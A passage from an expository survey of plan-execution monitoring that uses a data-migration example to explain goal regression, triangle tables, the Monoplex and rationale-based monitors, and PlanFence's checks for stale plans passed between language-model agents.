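| Changed | Changed | The late batch arrives and the executor copies it before switching | The late batch arrives and the executor, pressed for time, drops the check as well |

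In the bad example in the top row, as with the table missing from Monday's inventory, the approval was mistaken from the start.

A changed situation can also make part of a plan unnecessary. Fritz and McIlraith's procedure for monitoring validity can skip such parts. Before each action, the executor works backwards from the last step to find the latest one from which the rest of the plan will still reach the goal, and performs that step. If someone has already loaded the truck, the executor skips the loading and drives off. Plan closeness has fallen because its actions now differ from the approved list, but nothing has gone wrong. In the migration, though, the goal would have to mention the records, or the same procedure could skip a step that protected them.

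When the situation has changed, staying close to the original plan can break more commitments to other agents than departing further from it. Talamadupula and colleagues tested three ways of replanning on 48 problems in a simulated warehouse where packages fell off their carriers and vehicles broke down. The planner produced new plans as quickly as possible, dropped as few of the original actions as possible, or kept as many commitments to other agents as possible. A commitment might be that a certain forklift would hold a certain package. The plans closest to the original generally broke the most commitments. The researchers suggest this is partly because an action kept from the old plan may no longer serve its original purpose in the changed warehouse. The simulation counted every broken commitment as equally serious, so the results don't show how much damage the broken commitments caused.

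### Splitting a loss between the plan and the situation

When both have changed, some arithmetic can separate their effects. Let V(π, M) be the probability that every approved property holds when an executor carries out plan π in situation M. The approver judged π in M. The executor now has a plan π′ in situation M′. To compare the two, subtract and add V(π, M′), which is the value of the approved plan in the present situation:

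V(π′, M′) − V(π, M) = [V(π′, M′) − V(π, M′)] + [V(π, M′) − V(π, M)]

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

|V(π′, M′) − V(π, M)| ≤ |V(π′, M′) − V(π, M′)| + |V(π, M′) − V(π, M)|

The first term on the right is the effect of changing the plan while the situation stays as it is now. The second is the effect of the changed situation on the plan the approver saw.

Suppose that after the approval the other team starts writing to the old store at unpredictable times. The approved plan's chance of keeping every approved property falls from 0.98 to 0.70. The executor adds a second copy before the switch, but this raises the chance only to 0.75 because many records arrive too late for it.

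| | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan term | \|0.75 − 0.70\| | 0.05 |
| Situation term | \|0.70 − 0.98\| | 0.28 |
| Upper limit on the total change | 0.05 + 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Actual change | \|0.75 − 0.98\| | 0.23 |

The actual change is smaller than the limit because the two effects work in opposite directions. The change in the situation subtracted 0.28, and the repair added 0.05. Someone who reviewed only the edit would correctly see a small improvement, but could easily miss that the plan is now much riskier than the one the approver accepted.

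If the executor does not change the plan, π′ equals π and the plan term is zero, but the situation term can be anything from 0 to 1. In the original example, with a single batch that has certainly arrived, the situation term is 0.98 because the unchanged plan is then sure to lose records.

The plan term is different from plan distance. The extra copying step gives an order-sensitive distance of 1/9 in both examples, but its effect on the chance of success differs. It adds 0.05 when writes are unpredictable, and could raise the chance from 0 to nearly 0.98 with the single Wednesday batch.

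The split also depends on whether the edit or the change in situation is counted first. If the repaired plan would have scored 0.97 in the original situation, counting the edit first would attribute 0.01 to the edit and 0.22 to the situation. Both calculations are correct, but the one that uses V(π, M′) is more useful for an approval because it shows what has happened to the plan that the approver judged.

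Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same technique of adding and subtracting a value to limit how much an agent can lose by finding the best course of action in an imperfect model of the world and then following it in the real one. Compared with the best course in the real world, the agent loses at most twice the largest difference between the value of any one fixed course of action in the model and its value in the real world.

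### When a small change in the situation has a small effect

The situation term has a useful limit if the world has changed only slightly at each step. If a plan has H steps, and for each step the probability of any outcome is within ε of what it was at approval, then the probability of any outcome of the whole plan has changed by at most Hε. For 20 steps and ε = 0.005, the limit is 20 × 0.005 = 0.10. A plan that had a 0.98 chance at approval of keeping its approved properties now has at least a 0.88 chance.

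We can see why by replacing the old world with the new one a step at a time. At first, all 20 steps behave as they did at approval. Then the last step behaves as it does now, then the last two, and so on until all of them do. Each replacement changes the behaviour of one step, so it can move the final probability by at most 0.005, and all 20 together can move it by at most 0.1.

The limit ε has to hold in every state the plan might reach, including unlikely ones. If an approved property, such as losing no records, concerns what happens while the plan is carried out, the description of the state also has to include the relevant history.

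This result derives from the "simulation lemma" in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted to know when an agent that learns about an unfamiliar environment by acting in it can rely on its model of that environment. The environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action in each state leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. The lemma shows that if the model's probabilities and rewards are all close enough to the true ones, a course of action will earn nearly the same total reward in the model as in reality.

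Kearns and Singh stated a different condition from the simple Hε rule. It applies to each transition between states, and the accuracy it requires depends on the number of states, because many tiny errors can add up. According to Lobel and Parr, later researchers replaced it with a condition on all the outcomes of a step taken together, and the simple rule follows from that version.

Lobel and Parr also show that the simple rule is too pessimistic for long plans, because it counts some probability more than once. If the old and new worlds share at least 1 − ε of the probability at each step, they share at least (1 − ε)ᴴ of it after H steps, so the difference is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.005, the two limits are as follows.

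| Steps | Simple limit, Hε | Tighter limit, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 2.50 | 0.92 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the simple limit is useless from 200 steps onwards. The tighter limit stays below 1 when ε is below 1, but by 500 steps it is so close to 1 that it is of little use.

The rule suits small, diffuse changes. If a network has become slightly less reliable, so that each of 20 file transfers is half a percentage point more likely to fail, an approver can see that the plan has lost at most about a tenth of its chance of success and may accept the loss. Someone still has to examine the network to find out that ε is 0.005, because the plan doesn't contain that information.

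The rule gives no useful limit if even one fact is completely reversed. The lemma compares two worlds that start from the same state, so a changed fact has to enter the calculation as an extra opening step, in which the world sets the facts. At approval there was no late batch, and now there certainly is one, so the probability of that outcome has moved from 0 to 1 and ε for the opening step is 1. Even if the other steps behave exactly as before, both limits come to 1, which holds for any two situations. Averaging over 20 steps doesn't help, because the average is only 0.05 but 20 × 0.05 is still 1.

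A limit of 1 is not evidence of danger either, since the harmless update to the staff laptops also produces it if the state description includes the laptops. Leaving such facts out safely requires knowing which facts the approved properties depend on. Planners can identify these by regression, working backwards through the plan's actions.

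## Working out which changes matter to a plan

Regression starts with the facts that should hold after an action and works out which facts must hold before it. The simplest version is for actions that add some facts to the state and delete others. If a fact has to be true afterwards, either the action adds it or it was true already, and the action must not delete it. The action's own preconditions must hold too, or it cannot run. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, write the rule as

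regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

where g is the set of facts needed after action a. In words, take out of g everything that a adds, then put in a's preconditions. If a deletes a fact in g, the result is undefined, because no earlier state would leave g true after a. Chen and colleagues apply the rule only to actions that add at least one needed fact, but it gives the right answer for other actions too.

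In their example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to fetch a cake from the backyard. The plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, return to the kitchen and put the cake down. Regressing the goal through the whole plan means applying the rule once for each action, from the last to the first.

| Steps still to run | What must be true now |
| --- | --- |
| None | The cake is in the kitchen |
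| Put down | The robot is in the kitchen and is holding the cake |
| Go back, put down | The robot is in the backyard and is holding the cake |
| Pick up, go back, put down | The robot and the cake are in the backyard, and the robot's hand is free |
| All four | The robot is in the kitchen, the cake is in the backyard, and the robot's hand is free |

The dog's position is part of the initial state, but it does not appear in the table, so the dog can wander off at any time without affecting the plan. The robot's free hand matters only until it picks up the cake. A fixed weight for each fact could not express this change in relevance from one step to the next.

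### Annotating a plan

Fritz and McIlraith use regression to define what a monitor should check. In their definition, a plan is valid in a situation if every action can run in its turn and the goal holds after the last one. In symbols, the plan α₁, …, αₘ is valid in situation S if

D ⊨ Goal(do(α₁…αₘ, S)) ∧ Poss(α₁…αₘ, S)

Here D is the description of how actions work, do(α₁…αₘ, S) is the situation that results from carrying out the plan in S, and Poss means that each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it. The symbol ⊨ means that what comes after it follows logically from D.

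An *annotated plan* attaches a condition Gᵢ to each step αᵢ. The planner computes Gᵢ by regressing the goal and the preconditions of all the steps from αᵢ onwards to the moment before αᵢ. The lower four rows of the cake table are the annotations for that plan. Each is a statement about the present, so the executor can test it without simulating the rest of the plan.

Fritz and McIlraith's monitoring loop works as follows.

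1. Observe the present situation, and stop if the goal already holds.
2. Otherwise test Gₘ, then Gₘ₋₁, and so on back towards G₁, until one of them holds.
3. Perform the step that belongs to that condition, then return to the beginning.
4. If none of the conditions holds, make a new plan.

By their Theorem 1, the loop performs step αᵢ exactly when the steps from αᵢ onwards are a valid plan in the present situation and no later step would also be a valid starting point. The executor therefore abandons a plan if it has stopped working and otherwise continues with it. "Working" here means that the plan will succeed if nothing else intervenes. Regression predicts only the effects of the plan's own actions, so the executor has to test again before each step in case something else has happened.

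The theorem does not guarantee that the executor will perform the approved steps in the approved order. If the cake slips from the robot's hand in the backyard, the condition for picking it up holds again, so the loop repeats that step. The loop can also skip steps, as in the earlier example of the truck that someone had already loaded. An executor that has to keep to the approved sequence could test only the condition for the next step and stop if that condition does not hold. It would stop short of the goal more often, but it would not repeat or skip steps.

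### Triangle tables

Robot researchers used this method long before anyone described it as regression. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two programs for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute: STRIPS, which made the plans, and PLANEX, which supervised their execution. Making a new plan after every action would have avoided many problems but taken too much computation, so PLANEX needed a stored plan that showed what each step was for.

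They stored it in a *triangle table*. Suppose the robot is in Room 1 and has to fetch a box from Room 2. The plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. In the table, an asterisk marks a fact that a step or the goal relies on.

| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for step 1 (go to Room 2) | Robot in Room 1\*, door joins the rooms\* | | |
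| Needed for step 2 (push the box to Room 1) | Box in Room 2\*, door joins the rooms\* | Robot in Room 2\* | |
| Needed at the end | The object is a box\* | | Box in Room 1\*, robot in Room 1 |

The facts that must hold before step 2 are the marked ones in its row and every row below it, excluding those in the column for step 2, since that step will supply them itself. They are that the box and the robot are in Room 2, that the door joins the rooms, and that the object is a box. Fikes and colleagues called this part of the table a *kernel*. Regression would produce the same facts.

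PLANEX tested the kernels backwards from the goal and performed the step belonging to the first one that was true. Fritz, in *Monitoring the Execution of Optimal Plans*, notes that the 2007 loop closely resembles this. Several systems from the 1980s and 1990 also used the technique, apparently without their designers noticing what they had in common. Fritz and McIlraith contributed a formal definition of it that works with other planners.

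PLANEX could also substitute objects in a plan, which an approver might not want to allow. Its stored plans had blanks in place of some objects, and it could fill these in differently during execution. In one scenario, the robot is about to push a box to a window so that it can climb up and close the window, but it finds another box already there and uses that one. (Fikes and colleagues say they imagined this, since their robot could not close windows.) Swapping one box for another is probably harmless, but an executor that could swap databases in the same way might delete a different one from the one the approver had in mind.

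### Regressing "no record is lost"

The data migration needs a slightly more general rule, because the effect of copying depends on what is in the old store at the time. After any action, a fact is true if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action did not make it false. Regressing the fact means replacing it with that whole condition.

Let old(r) mean that the old store holds record r, and new(r) that the new store holds it. Copying makes new(r) true for every record where old(r) is true. Deleting makes old(r) false for every record. Checking and switching change neither. A record survives if old(r) or new(r) is true at the end, so we start from that condition and work backwards.

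| Moment | Condition for record r to survive |
| --- | --- |
| After step 4 | old(r) or new(r) |
| Before step 4 (delete) | new(r) |
| Before step 3 (switch) | new(r) |
| Before step 2 (check) | new(r) |
| Before step 1 (copy) | old(r) or new(r) |

Before the copy, every record in either store meets the condition automatically. If the late batch arrives then, the executor will copy all 10,200 records and lose none. (The batch could still fill the new store, but then the copy could not run and the plan would not reach the deletion.) After the copy, the condition is that every record in the old store is also in the new one. If the same batch arrives then, it makes the condition false, and the same plan loses those 200 records.

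A monitor that is given only the goal and the preconditions would not detect this. The monitoring loop stops as soon as the goal holds, so suppose the goal includes both running the application on the new store and removing the old one. Suppose also that the check compares the two stores as they are when it runs. The annotations are then as follows.

| Next step | From the goal and preconditions | From "no record is lost" |
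| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Copy | Both stores are running and the new one has room | None |
| 2. Check | The copy is complete and the new store holds every record in the old one | The new store holds every record in the old one |
| 3. Switch | The check succeeded | The new store holds every record in the old one |
| 4. Delete | The application runs on the new store | The new store holds every record in the old one |

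If the batch arrives between the copy and the check, the check would fail and the switch could not run, so both columns catch it. From step 3 onwards the columns differ. "The check succeeded" is a fact about the past, so it is still true on Wednesday no matter how many records arrive after the check, and the monitor would let the executor delete the records.

Each approved property therefore needs its own annotation. These annotations are easy to add, because regressing "A and B" gives the regression of A together with the regression of B. Combining all the properties into one long goal would give the same answer, but separate annotations show which property a change threatens. This is useful because the approver may care much more about some properties than others.

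With the records annotation added, the loop would do something sensible on Wednesday. The conditions for steps 2, 3 and 4 all fail, but the condition for step 1 holds, so the executor would copy everything again, check again and then switch. The approver's cost limit could rule that out. Suppose copying costs $300, checking $100, switching $30 and deleting $20, or $450 in total. By Wednesday the company has spent $400 on the first two steps, and starting again would bring the total to $850, over the $500 limit. With all three properties annotated, no step passes, and the loop requests a new plan. Copying only the 200 missing records might cost very little, but the approved plan has no such step.

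Kvarnström and colleagues also state some properties separately from preconditions and effects, as global "monitor formulas" that must hold throughout any plan's execution. One example limits how long a drone may draw more than its normal maximum power. The monitor reports a violation as soon as the observations show one. This works well when a drone can briefly exceed a limit and then return within it. For the migration, though, a formula requiring every record to exist somewhere would first fail when the executor deleted the old store, too late to save the records. Regression turns the same property into a condition that fails on Wednesday, before the deletion.

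Some recent systems check less than this. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that runs each planned action as a Python function, tests whether the action had its expected effects, and replans if it failed. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a system for two-armed robots in which a vision-language model checks each stage's preconditions beforehand and its results afterwards. If a check is inconclusive, the system gathers more evidence before continuing. These checks are good at catching a failed grasp. Checking effects would not reveal the late batch in the migration, though, because all four steps would have their expected effects and the batch is not an effect of any of them.

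### Changes that matter only in combination

Regression also handles changes that interact, which defeated the attempt to give each fact its own weight. In the earlier example, a nightly backup could restore the late records. If the approver is content for a record to be recoverable, the condition before deletion becomes

for every record r in the old store: new(r) or backup(r)

This condition fails only if new records arrive while the backup is off, which is the one combination that loses them.

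"Recoverable" is a derived fact, meaning that no action changes it directly but it follows from other facts by a rule. Such rules, called axioms, make regression harder, so Little and Muise (2026) use an approximation in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*. Exact regression gives a condition that holds if and only if the plan will work. Their version gives a simple list of facts that is enough for the plan to work but may include more than the plan needs. The list cannot contain an "or", so for a given record it would have to specify either the new store or the backup. A check against the list might then raise a false alarm if the record moved from one to the other, but it would not pass a plan that was going to fail.

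Little and Muise's approximation cut the number of variables a monitor had to consider by up to 70%. In several of their test domains, the executor recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time without making a new plan.

### From plans that work to plans that are best

If an approver accepted a plan because it had the lowest cost, the monitor has to check whether that is still true, as well as whether the plan is still valid. Fritz and McIlraith call a plan *optimal* in a situation if it is valid there and no other valid plan is preferable. Their monitor, Monoplex, regresses both the goal and the plan's cost, and does the same for the alternatives that the planner rejected.

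In the earlier example of the two markets, both plans cost the same at 20 items, so increasing the order from 10 items to 15 changes a relevant fact but not the choice of plan. Monoplex uses regressed formulas of this sort and re-evaluates only those that contain a changed fact.

Fritz and McIlraith prove that if Monoplex continues with a plan, the plan is optimal. But Monoplex may also trigger replanning when the current plan is still the best. This happens because the planner stopped extending most of the rejected alternatives once it had found its best plan, so it has only an optimistic estimate of how good they would be if completed. An alternative may look better than the current plan on that estimate but turn out to be worse, or fail to reach the goal at all.

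The market experiment from the previous section shows how often this matters. These are Monoplex's verdicts on the 2,574 cases.

| Monoplex's verdict | Cases | What replanning found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still optimal | 1,785 | Not needed |
| No longer valid | 105 | A new plan was necessary |
| Undecided | 684 | The old plan was still optimal in 340 cases and no longer optimal in 344 |

Monoplex had nothing to re-evaluate in the 545 cases where the change touched no relevant fact. On average it was about 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch, and it was slower in only eight cases. On a second set of problems, about production scheduling, it averaged about 140 times as fast. A few cases in which replanning was extremely slow can raise such averages a lot, but the reason for the gain is clear enough, since only 1.18% of the preconditions that the planner evaluated when replanning had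 been affected by the change.

Speed mattered to Fritz and McIlraith because they had worked with football-playing robots, which observe the pitch about ten times a second. A company with a human approver has more reason to care how often that person is interrupted. If every request for a new plan in this experiment had gone to a person, Monoplex would have saved them 69% of the reviews, compared with 83% for a perfect monitor. An approver who wanted only a working plan could have relied on the simpler validity check, which is exact.

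### Watching fixed facts, and plans with a flexible order

A simpler method suits static facts, which none of the plan's actions can change. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes how ROSPlan, a planning system for robots, builds a "filter" for each plan from the static preconditions of its actions and the objects those preconditions mention. If new information removes or alters anything in the filter, ROSPlan notifies the planner.

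In their example, an underwater vehicle inspects a site by moving between waypoints. At time 215 in the plan, it detects that there is no route between waypoints 32 and 36. The plan does not use that route until time 401, so the planner receives the warning well before the vehicle gets there. The filter can also explain why a new plan is necessary, since it identifies both the fact that changed and the later action that depended on it. Such early warnings require monitoring, and Boutilier's *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* points out that monitoring generally takes substantial resources.

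The filter is equivalent to the easiest case of regression, in which no action can add or delete a fact, so regression carries it back unchanged from the step that needs it to the present. In the migration, however, the contents of the old store are not static, and no precondition requires them to match the new store after the check has succeeded. A filter for the migration would therefore not contain the fact altered by the late batch.

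Some plans also leave the order of some steps open. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) regress the goal through every order such a plan permits, sharing the work where the orders overlap. They call a plan *viable* if the executor can still finish it in at least one of those orders. They compile the resulting conditions into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in the next action.

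On standard benchmark problems, looking up an action in a diagram was 2 to 17 times as fast as testing a fixed sequence's conditions one by one. Allowing different orders also let the executor continue from up to 2.5 times as many states. But a plan with k steps in no fixed order has 2ᵏ − 1 conditions, or 32,767 for 15 steps, and Muise and colleagues found the method unwieldy beyond that size. An approver who accepts such a plan accepts every order it permits, so any property that depends on the order also needs an annotation.

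### What regression cannot find

Regression uses a description of how the actions work, which Fritz and McIlraith assume stays the same. Suppose that after Monday a software update makes the delete command erase backups as well. Monday's annotation still requires each record to be in the new store or in a backup. If the late records are only in a backup, the monitor finds the condition true and allows the deletion, and the records are lost. If someone notices the change and corrects the description of the delete command, they can easily repeat the regression and get the right condition, which is that each record must be in the new store.

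The executor also needs a good estimate of the present state, which Fritz and McIlraith assume something else supplies. The estimate can be incomplete, because their monitor continues only if the known facts guarantee the condition, so missing information stops the plan. Many planning systems have a less cautious default. In Chen and colleagues' version, the planner treats any fact not on its list as false. If Monday's inventory omits a table in the old store, an executor with that default would conclude that the table doesn't exist, and its test would pass.

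Sensors and databases can also give wrong readings. Kvarnström and colleagues write tolerance into the formulas, for example by allowing a drone's measured speed to exceed its limit briefly in case one reading is faulty. This reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. For a step the executor cannot reverse, such as deletion, a false alarm is usually better than detecting a real problem late. A correct reading can also go out of date, so the last comparison of the stores should come as late as possible, or the old store should already be read-only when they are compared.

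A monitor can detect a problem earlier if it has information about a future event. Suppose another team's job is scheduled to write to the old store on Wednesday night, before the switch. The monitor can insert the job into the plan as an extra action and regress through it. The new records would have to be in the new store before the job had created them, which is impossible, so the annotation fails as soon as the monitor receives the schedule.

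Some approved properties concern the past as well as the present. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a grilling robot that succeeds only if it cooks the meat before putting it on the serving plate. The state therefore has to include whether the meat was cooked. In the migration, if someone erased a record from both stores on Tuesday, every record left in the old store could still be in the new one, and the annotation would hold. Only a log of what the stores used to contain would reveal the loss.

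The hardest changes to catch involve facts that the model leaves out. Suppose that on Wednesday no late batch arrives, but the finance team starts producing its monthly report from the old store. All three annotations still hold. The application will run on the new store, no record will be lost and the cost will stay under $500, but the deletion will break the report. The model has no fact about who reads from the old store, so regression has no condition about it to carry back. Muise (2014), in *Exploiting Relevance to Improve Robustness and Flexibility in Plan Generation and Execution*, observes that an agent's model of the world is often incomplete or incorrect. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* warns that a plan made with partial knowledge may omit requirements involving objects the robot has not seen.

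The approver may well have assumed on Monday that nobody else used the old store. If someone had recorded that assumption as an approved property and set up the monitor to detect who was reading from the store, regression would have been simple. None of the four steps affects which other teams use the store, so the condition would have been the same before every step, and it would have failed as soon as the finance team ran its report.

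## Keeping track of why a plan was chosen

A plan can still work when nobody would choose it any more, as with Market 1 once the order grew to 30 items. To detect this, a monitor needs both the conditions that regression attaches to the plan's steps and a record of why someone chose the plan, which usually includes the other options they had.

The same can happen to the data migration. Suppose the approver preferred the cloud supplier's own transfer service, but accepted the four-step plan as the best available because the supplier did not offer that service in the company's region. On Wednesday no late batch arrives, but the supplier starts offering the service in the region. The four steps would still move the application, keep every record and cost $450, but the approver's reason for accepting them no longer applies.

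### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

Veloso and colleagues proposed *rationale-based monitoring* for cases like this. A planner decides which action to use for each goal, which objects to use it on, and which new goals the action creates. These decisions often depend on the current state of the world. For example, a planner may choose an action over the alternatives because all its preconditions already hold. The facts behind such decisions make up the plan's *rationale*, and the planner creates monitors for them as it plans. A monitor "fires" when its fact changes. Unlike triangle tables, these monitors also run during planning.

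*Plan-based monitors* watch facts that support the current plan, and *alternative-based monitors* watch facts that led the planner to reject other options. Both kinds come in three types.

| Type of monitor | What it watches | A change that affects the current plan | A change that favours a rejected option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgoal | Preconditions that the planner's own actions could bring about | A precondition that the planner took for granted becomes false | A missing precondition of the rejected action becomes true |
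| Usability condition | Preconditions outside the planner's control | Fog closes in on Pittsburgh, where a helicopter was going to land | The weather clears in Washington, the preferred landing place |
| Quantified condition | Membership of a set, when an action requires something of every member | Another package arrives at a depot where the truck must load them all | The trucks that the rejected plan would have had to move leave the dock |

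A monitor that fires can suggest three responses. The planner can *add* steps, such as loading the extra package. It can *cut* steps that have become unnecessary, provided they serve no other purpose in the plan. Or it can *jump* to an option it had rejected. Alternative-based monitors only suggest jumps. A plan-based monitor on a usability condition also suggests only a jump, because the planner cannot change such a condition, for example by lifting the fog. In the migration, the transfer service's availability is a usability condition of a rejected option, so the monitor would suggest a jump to that option if the service opened.

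Veloso and colleagues built the method into a planner called Prodigy and ran some preliminary experiments. In one, Prodigy had to build a chain of up to 30 steps, each of which needed the result of the previous step and one of two resources. Only one resource was available at the start. Partway through planning, the researchers supplied the second resource and the result that the last step needed, so that a single step would now reach the goal. Prodigy found a plan sooner than it did when nothing changed, and it saved more time when the change came earlier. The experiment shows less about rejected options than it seems to, because the first resource was still available and cutting the current plan down to its last step would have worked just as well.

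In a second experiment, which was a better test, the researchers removed the resource that the plan was using, and no action could restore it. With monitoring, Prodigy switched to the other resource and produced a correct plan, but without monitoring it produced a faulty one. They also tried a simplified military problem, in which making a river impassable required destroying every crossing. When a new crossing was discovered during planning, Prodigy added a goal to destroy it.

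Dannenhauer and Cox (2017), in *Rationale-Based Visual Planning Monitors for Cognitive Systems*, connected monitors of this kind to a robot's vision system. In their simulation, the planner had to move a burning block, and the only fire extinguisher was inside the bottom block of a tower of up to 100 blocks. If the fire went out after 10 planning steps, the planner removed everything related to the extinguisher and finished after 20 steps, however tall the tower was. Their algorithm monitors only the preconditions of actions in the current plan, so it would miss a change like the opening of the transfer service.

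Veloso and colleagues left open how the planner should decide whether a change that fires a monitor is a good enough reason to alter the plan. Fritz and McIlraith describe the 1998 treatment of optimality as informal and limited. Their own monitor, Monoplex, covers one kind of reason, cost. Their later paper, *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2009), deals with changes that occur while the planner is still working, and separates relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

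### Up-to-date memory and an out-of-date plan

In these systems the planner keeps its own reasons. When one agent plans and another executes, the reasons may be lost when the plan is passed on. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, studied this problem in language-model agents that pass plans to one another through shared memory.

Their example is a shipping order. A planner reads version 3 of the customer's requirement, r₃, and stores a shipping plan, p₃. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, r₄, but nobody replaces the plan. Later, another agent retrieves the latest requirement, r₄, and the latest plan, which is still p₃, and ships the order. p₃ is a *stale plan*, one derived from facts that have since been superseded. A check on whether the agent's memory is up to date misses this because both records are the newest of their kind.

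Chen and colleagues compare three versions of each input x that matters to a pending action:

- F(x), the version behind the plan
- C(x), the version that the executor holds
- H(x), the version that the input's owner has now

The action is *observation-current* if C(x) = H(x) for every declared input x, and *derivation-current* if F(x) = H(x) for every declared input x. Neither property implies the other, as two cases show.

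| Case | Behind the plan, F | Held by the executor, C | Held by the owner, H | Observation-current? | Derivation-current? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The executor has r₄ but follows p₃ | r₃ | r₄ | r₄ | Yes | No |
| The executor receives a new plan, p₄, made from r₄, but its own copy of the requirement is still r₃ | r₄ | r₃ | r₄ | No | Yes |

Giving an executor better information about the present improves only the first kind of currency. Their system, PlanFence, tests both. Every stored plan links to the exact versions of the records its planner received. Before any "protected" action, one the application holds back until a check succeeds, PlanFence does the following:

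1. It follows the links back from the plan to each declared input. The route can be indirect, for example from a plan to a review and from the review to r₃. If a record on the way is missing, or two routes lead to different versions of the same input, PlanFence blocks the action.
2. It queries the owner of each input for the current version, and fetches that version if the executor's copy is out of date.
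3. If F, C and H agree for every input, it releases the action.
4. If they disagree, it requests one new plan made from the current inputs and repeats the check. If they disagree again, it blocks the action.

The check still detects a stale plan after the executor's memory is updated, because p₃ keeps its link to r₃ whatever arrives later. The check is also stricter than derivation currency requires. In the second case in the table, PlanFence requests a new plan even though the existing one is up to date.

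PlanFence has no approver. In the live experiments, the executor produced the replacement itself and went ahead once the versions agreed. If a company used the same procedure for approved plans, the executor could carry out a plan that the approver had never seen.

### How well the check worked

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check. Only 3 executors had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the 30 plans were based on the original requirement. In 15 of those 28 runs, the executor had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action. In 10 others, it took the right action despite the outdated plan. The researchers decided to count outdated plans only after looking at the runs, so they treat this result as a reason for further tests.

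The researchers then used *S-Bus*, the validator from Khan (2026), to investigate why existing tools miss the problem. S-Bus logs the records each agent reads during a session and rejects a change if any of them has a newer version. The researchers replayed 30 recorded decisions in which the requirement changed after planning.

| Evidence available | Changes detected when one session both plans and acts | Changes detected when the executor inherits the plan |
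| --- | --- | --- |
| S-Bus with its session log | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| S-Bus with the versions behind the plan | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| PlanFence | 29/30 | 29/30 |

PlanFence's two missing cases timed out during start-up. The executor's session log contained r₄, which the executor had read, but not r₃, which only the planner had read. Once S-Bus received r₃, the older version, it detected every change with the same logic as before. The problem was therefore missing evidence, which PlanFence avoids because its plan carries the evidence from one agent to the next.

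The live test used five agents running on a Qwen3.5 model, with 30 tasks involving reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. The requirement changed once in each task, after planning and before the protected action. An executor that checked only whether its memory was fresh acted on the stale plan all 30 times. With PlanFence, the agents completed all 30 tasks correctly, as they did with a system that kept every plan and its inputs in one central store.

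The comparison put the freshness-only executor at a disadvantage, because it updated its memory only after choosing its action. In a later run, an executor that updated first chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. But none of those tasks succeeded, because an auditor agent was still reading the old requirement and changed the right action to a wrong one. PlanFence gives the current inputs to the auditor as well, which probably explains some of PlanFence's success. The researchers didn't test an arrangement in which every agent updated before acting, which might have done as well as PlanFence in these tasks.

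Continuous synchronisation, another way to keep plans current, sends every change to every agent immediately. The agents can then compare a plan's inputs with versions they already have. The table gives the median delay per protected action in replayed workflows on an emulated mobile network, excluding the time the models take to generate text.

| Changes to inputs per protected action | Continuous synchronisation | PlanFence |
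| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms |

Synchronisation has less overhead than PlanFence up to about one change per action. Beyond that, its overhead keeps rising while PlanFence's stays almost flat. Synchronising less often reduces the delay but is unsafe. With one change per action, agents that synchronised half as often carried out 300 of 630 actions on stale plans. If days pass between a plan's approval and a single irreversible step, many changes are likely to happen before that step, so checking the plan just before it works better than constantly announcing changes.

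Allowing only one replan prevents the executor from replanning endlessly as requirements change, but it can also halt work. When replanning took two seconds and the requirement changed twice a second on average, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. It completed all 30 when unrelated records changed at the same rate. An input can also change in the brief gap between the check and the action. In one trial, an input changed about 9 milliseconds after its owner had confirmed it, and the action went ahead.

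### Premises that nobody declared

PlanFence relies on the application to declare which inputs matter. Chen and colleagues say it is safe to declare every record the planner received, since extra entries can only cause unnecessary replanning or blocking. But a plan can depend on facts that were never in a record. Suppose the migration's planner worked from Monday's inventory, and nobody updates the inventory when the late batch arrives on Wednesday. The inventory's owner still reports Monday's version, so all three versions agree and PlanFence releases the deletion. A monitor that compared the two stores directly would have stopped the deletion.

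Reading a plan is not a reliable way to find the assumptions behind it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, describe an assistant whose memory includes the user's move from Seattle to Austin. When the user asks for weekend ideas, its suggestions still suit someone in Seattle. By their definition, a response depends on a fact if changing the fact would change the substance of the response, whether or not the response mentions it. Models that audited responses for outdated premises found 44% to 100% of them when the user's question stated or presupposed the old fact, but only 6% to 38% for open-ended requests, where the premise usually went unstated.

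Sun and He therefore have the auditor start with the facts that have changed and test the response against each one. Combined with further checks on the dates and sources of the evidence, this modestly raised the score on a 400-scenario benchmark, from 0.686 to 0.736. The benchmark comes from *STALE* (2026), which found that agents may recognise that a memory is out of date and still not act on the new fact. The paper's prototype recognised the current facts 91% of the time but applied them in open-ended answers only 32% of the time.

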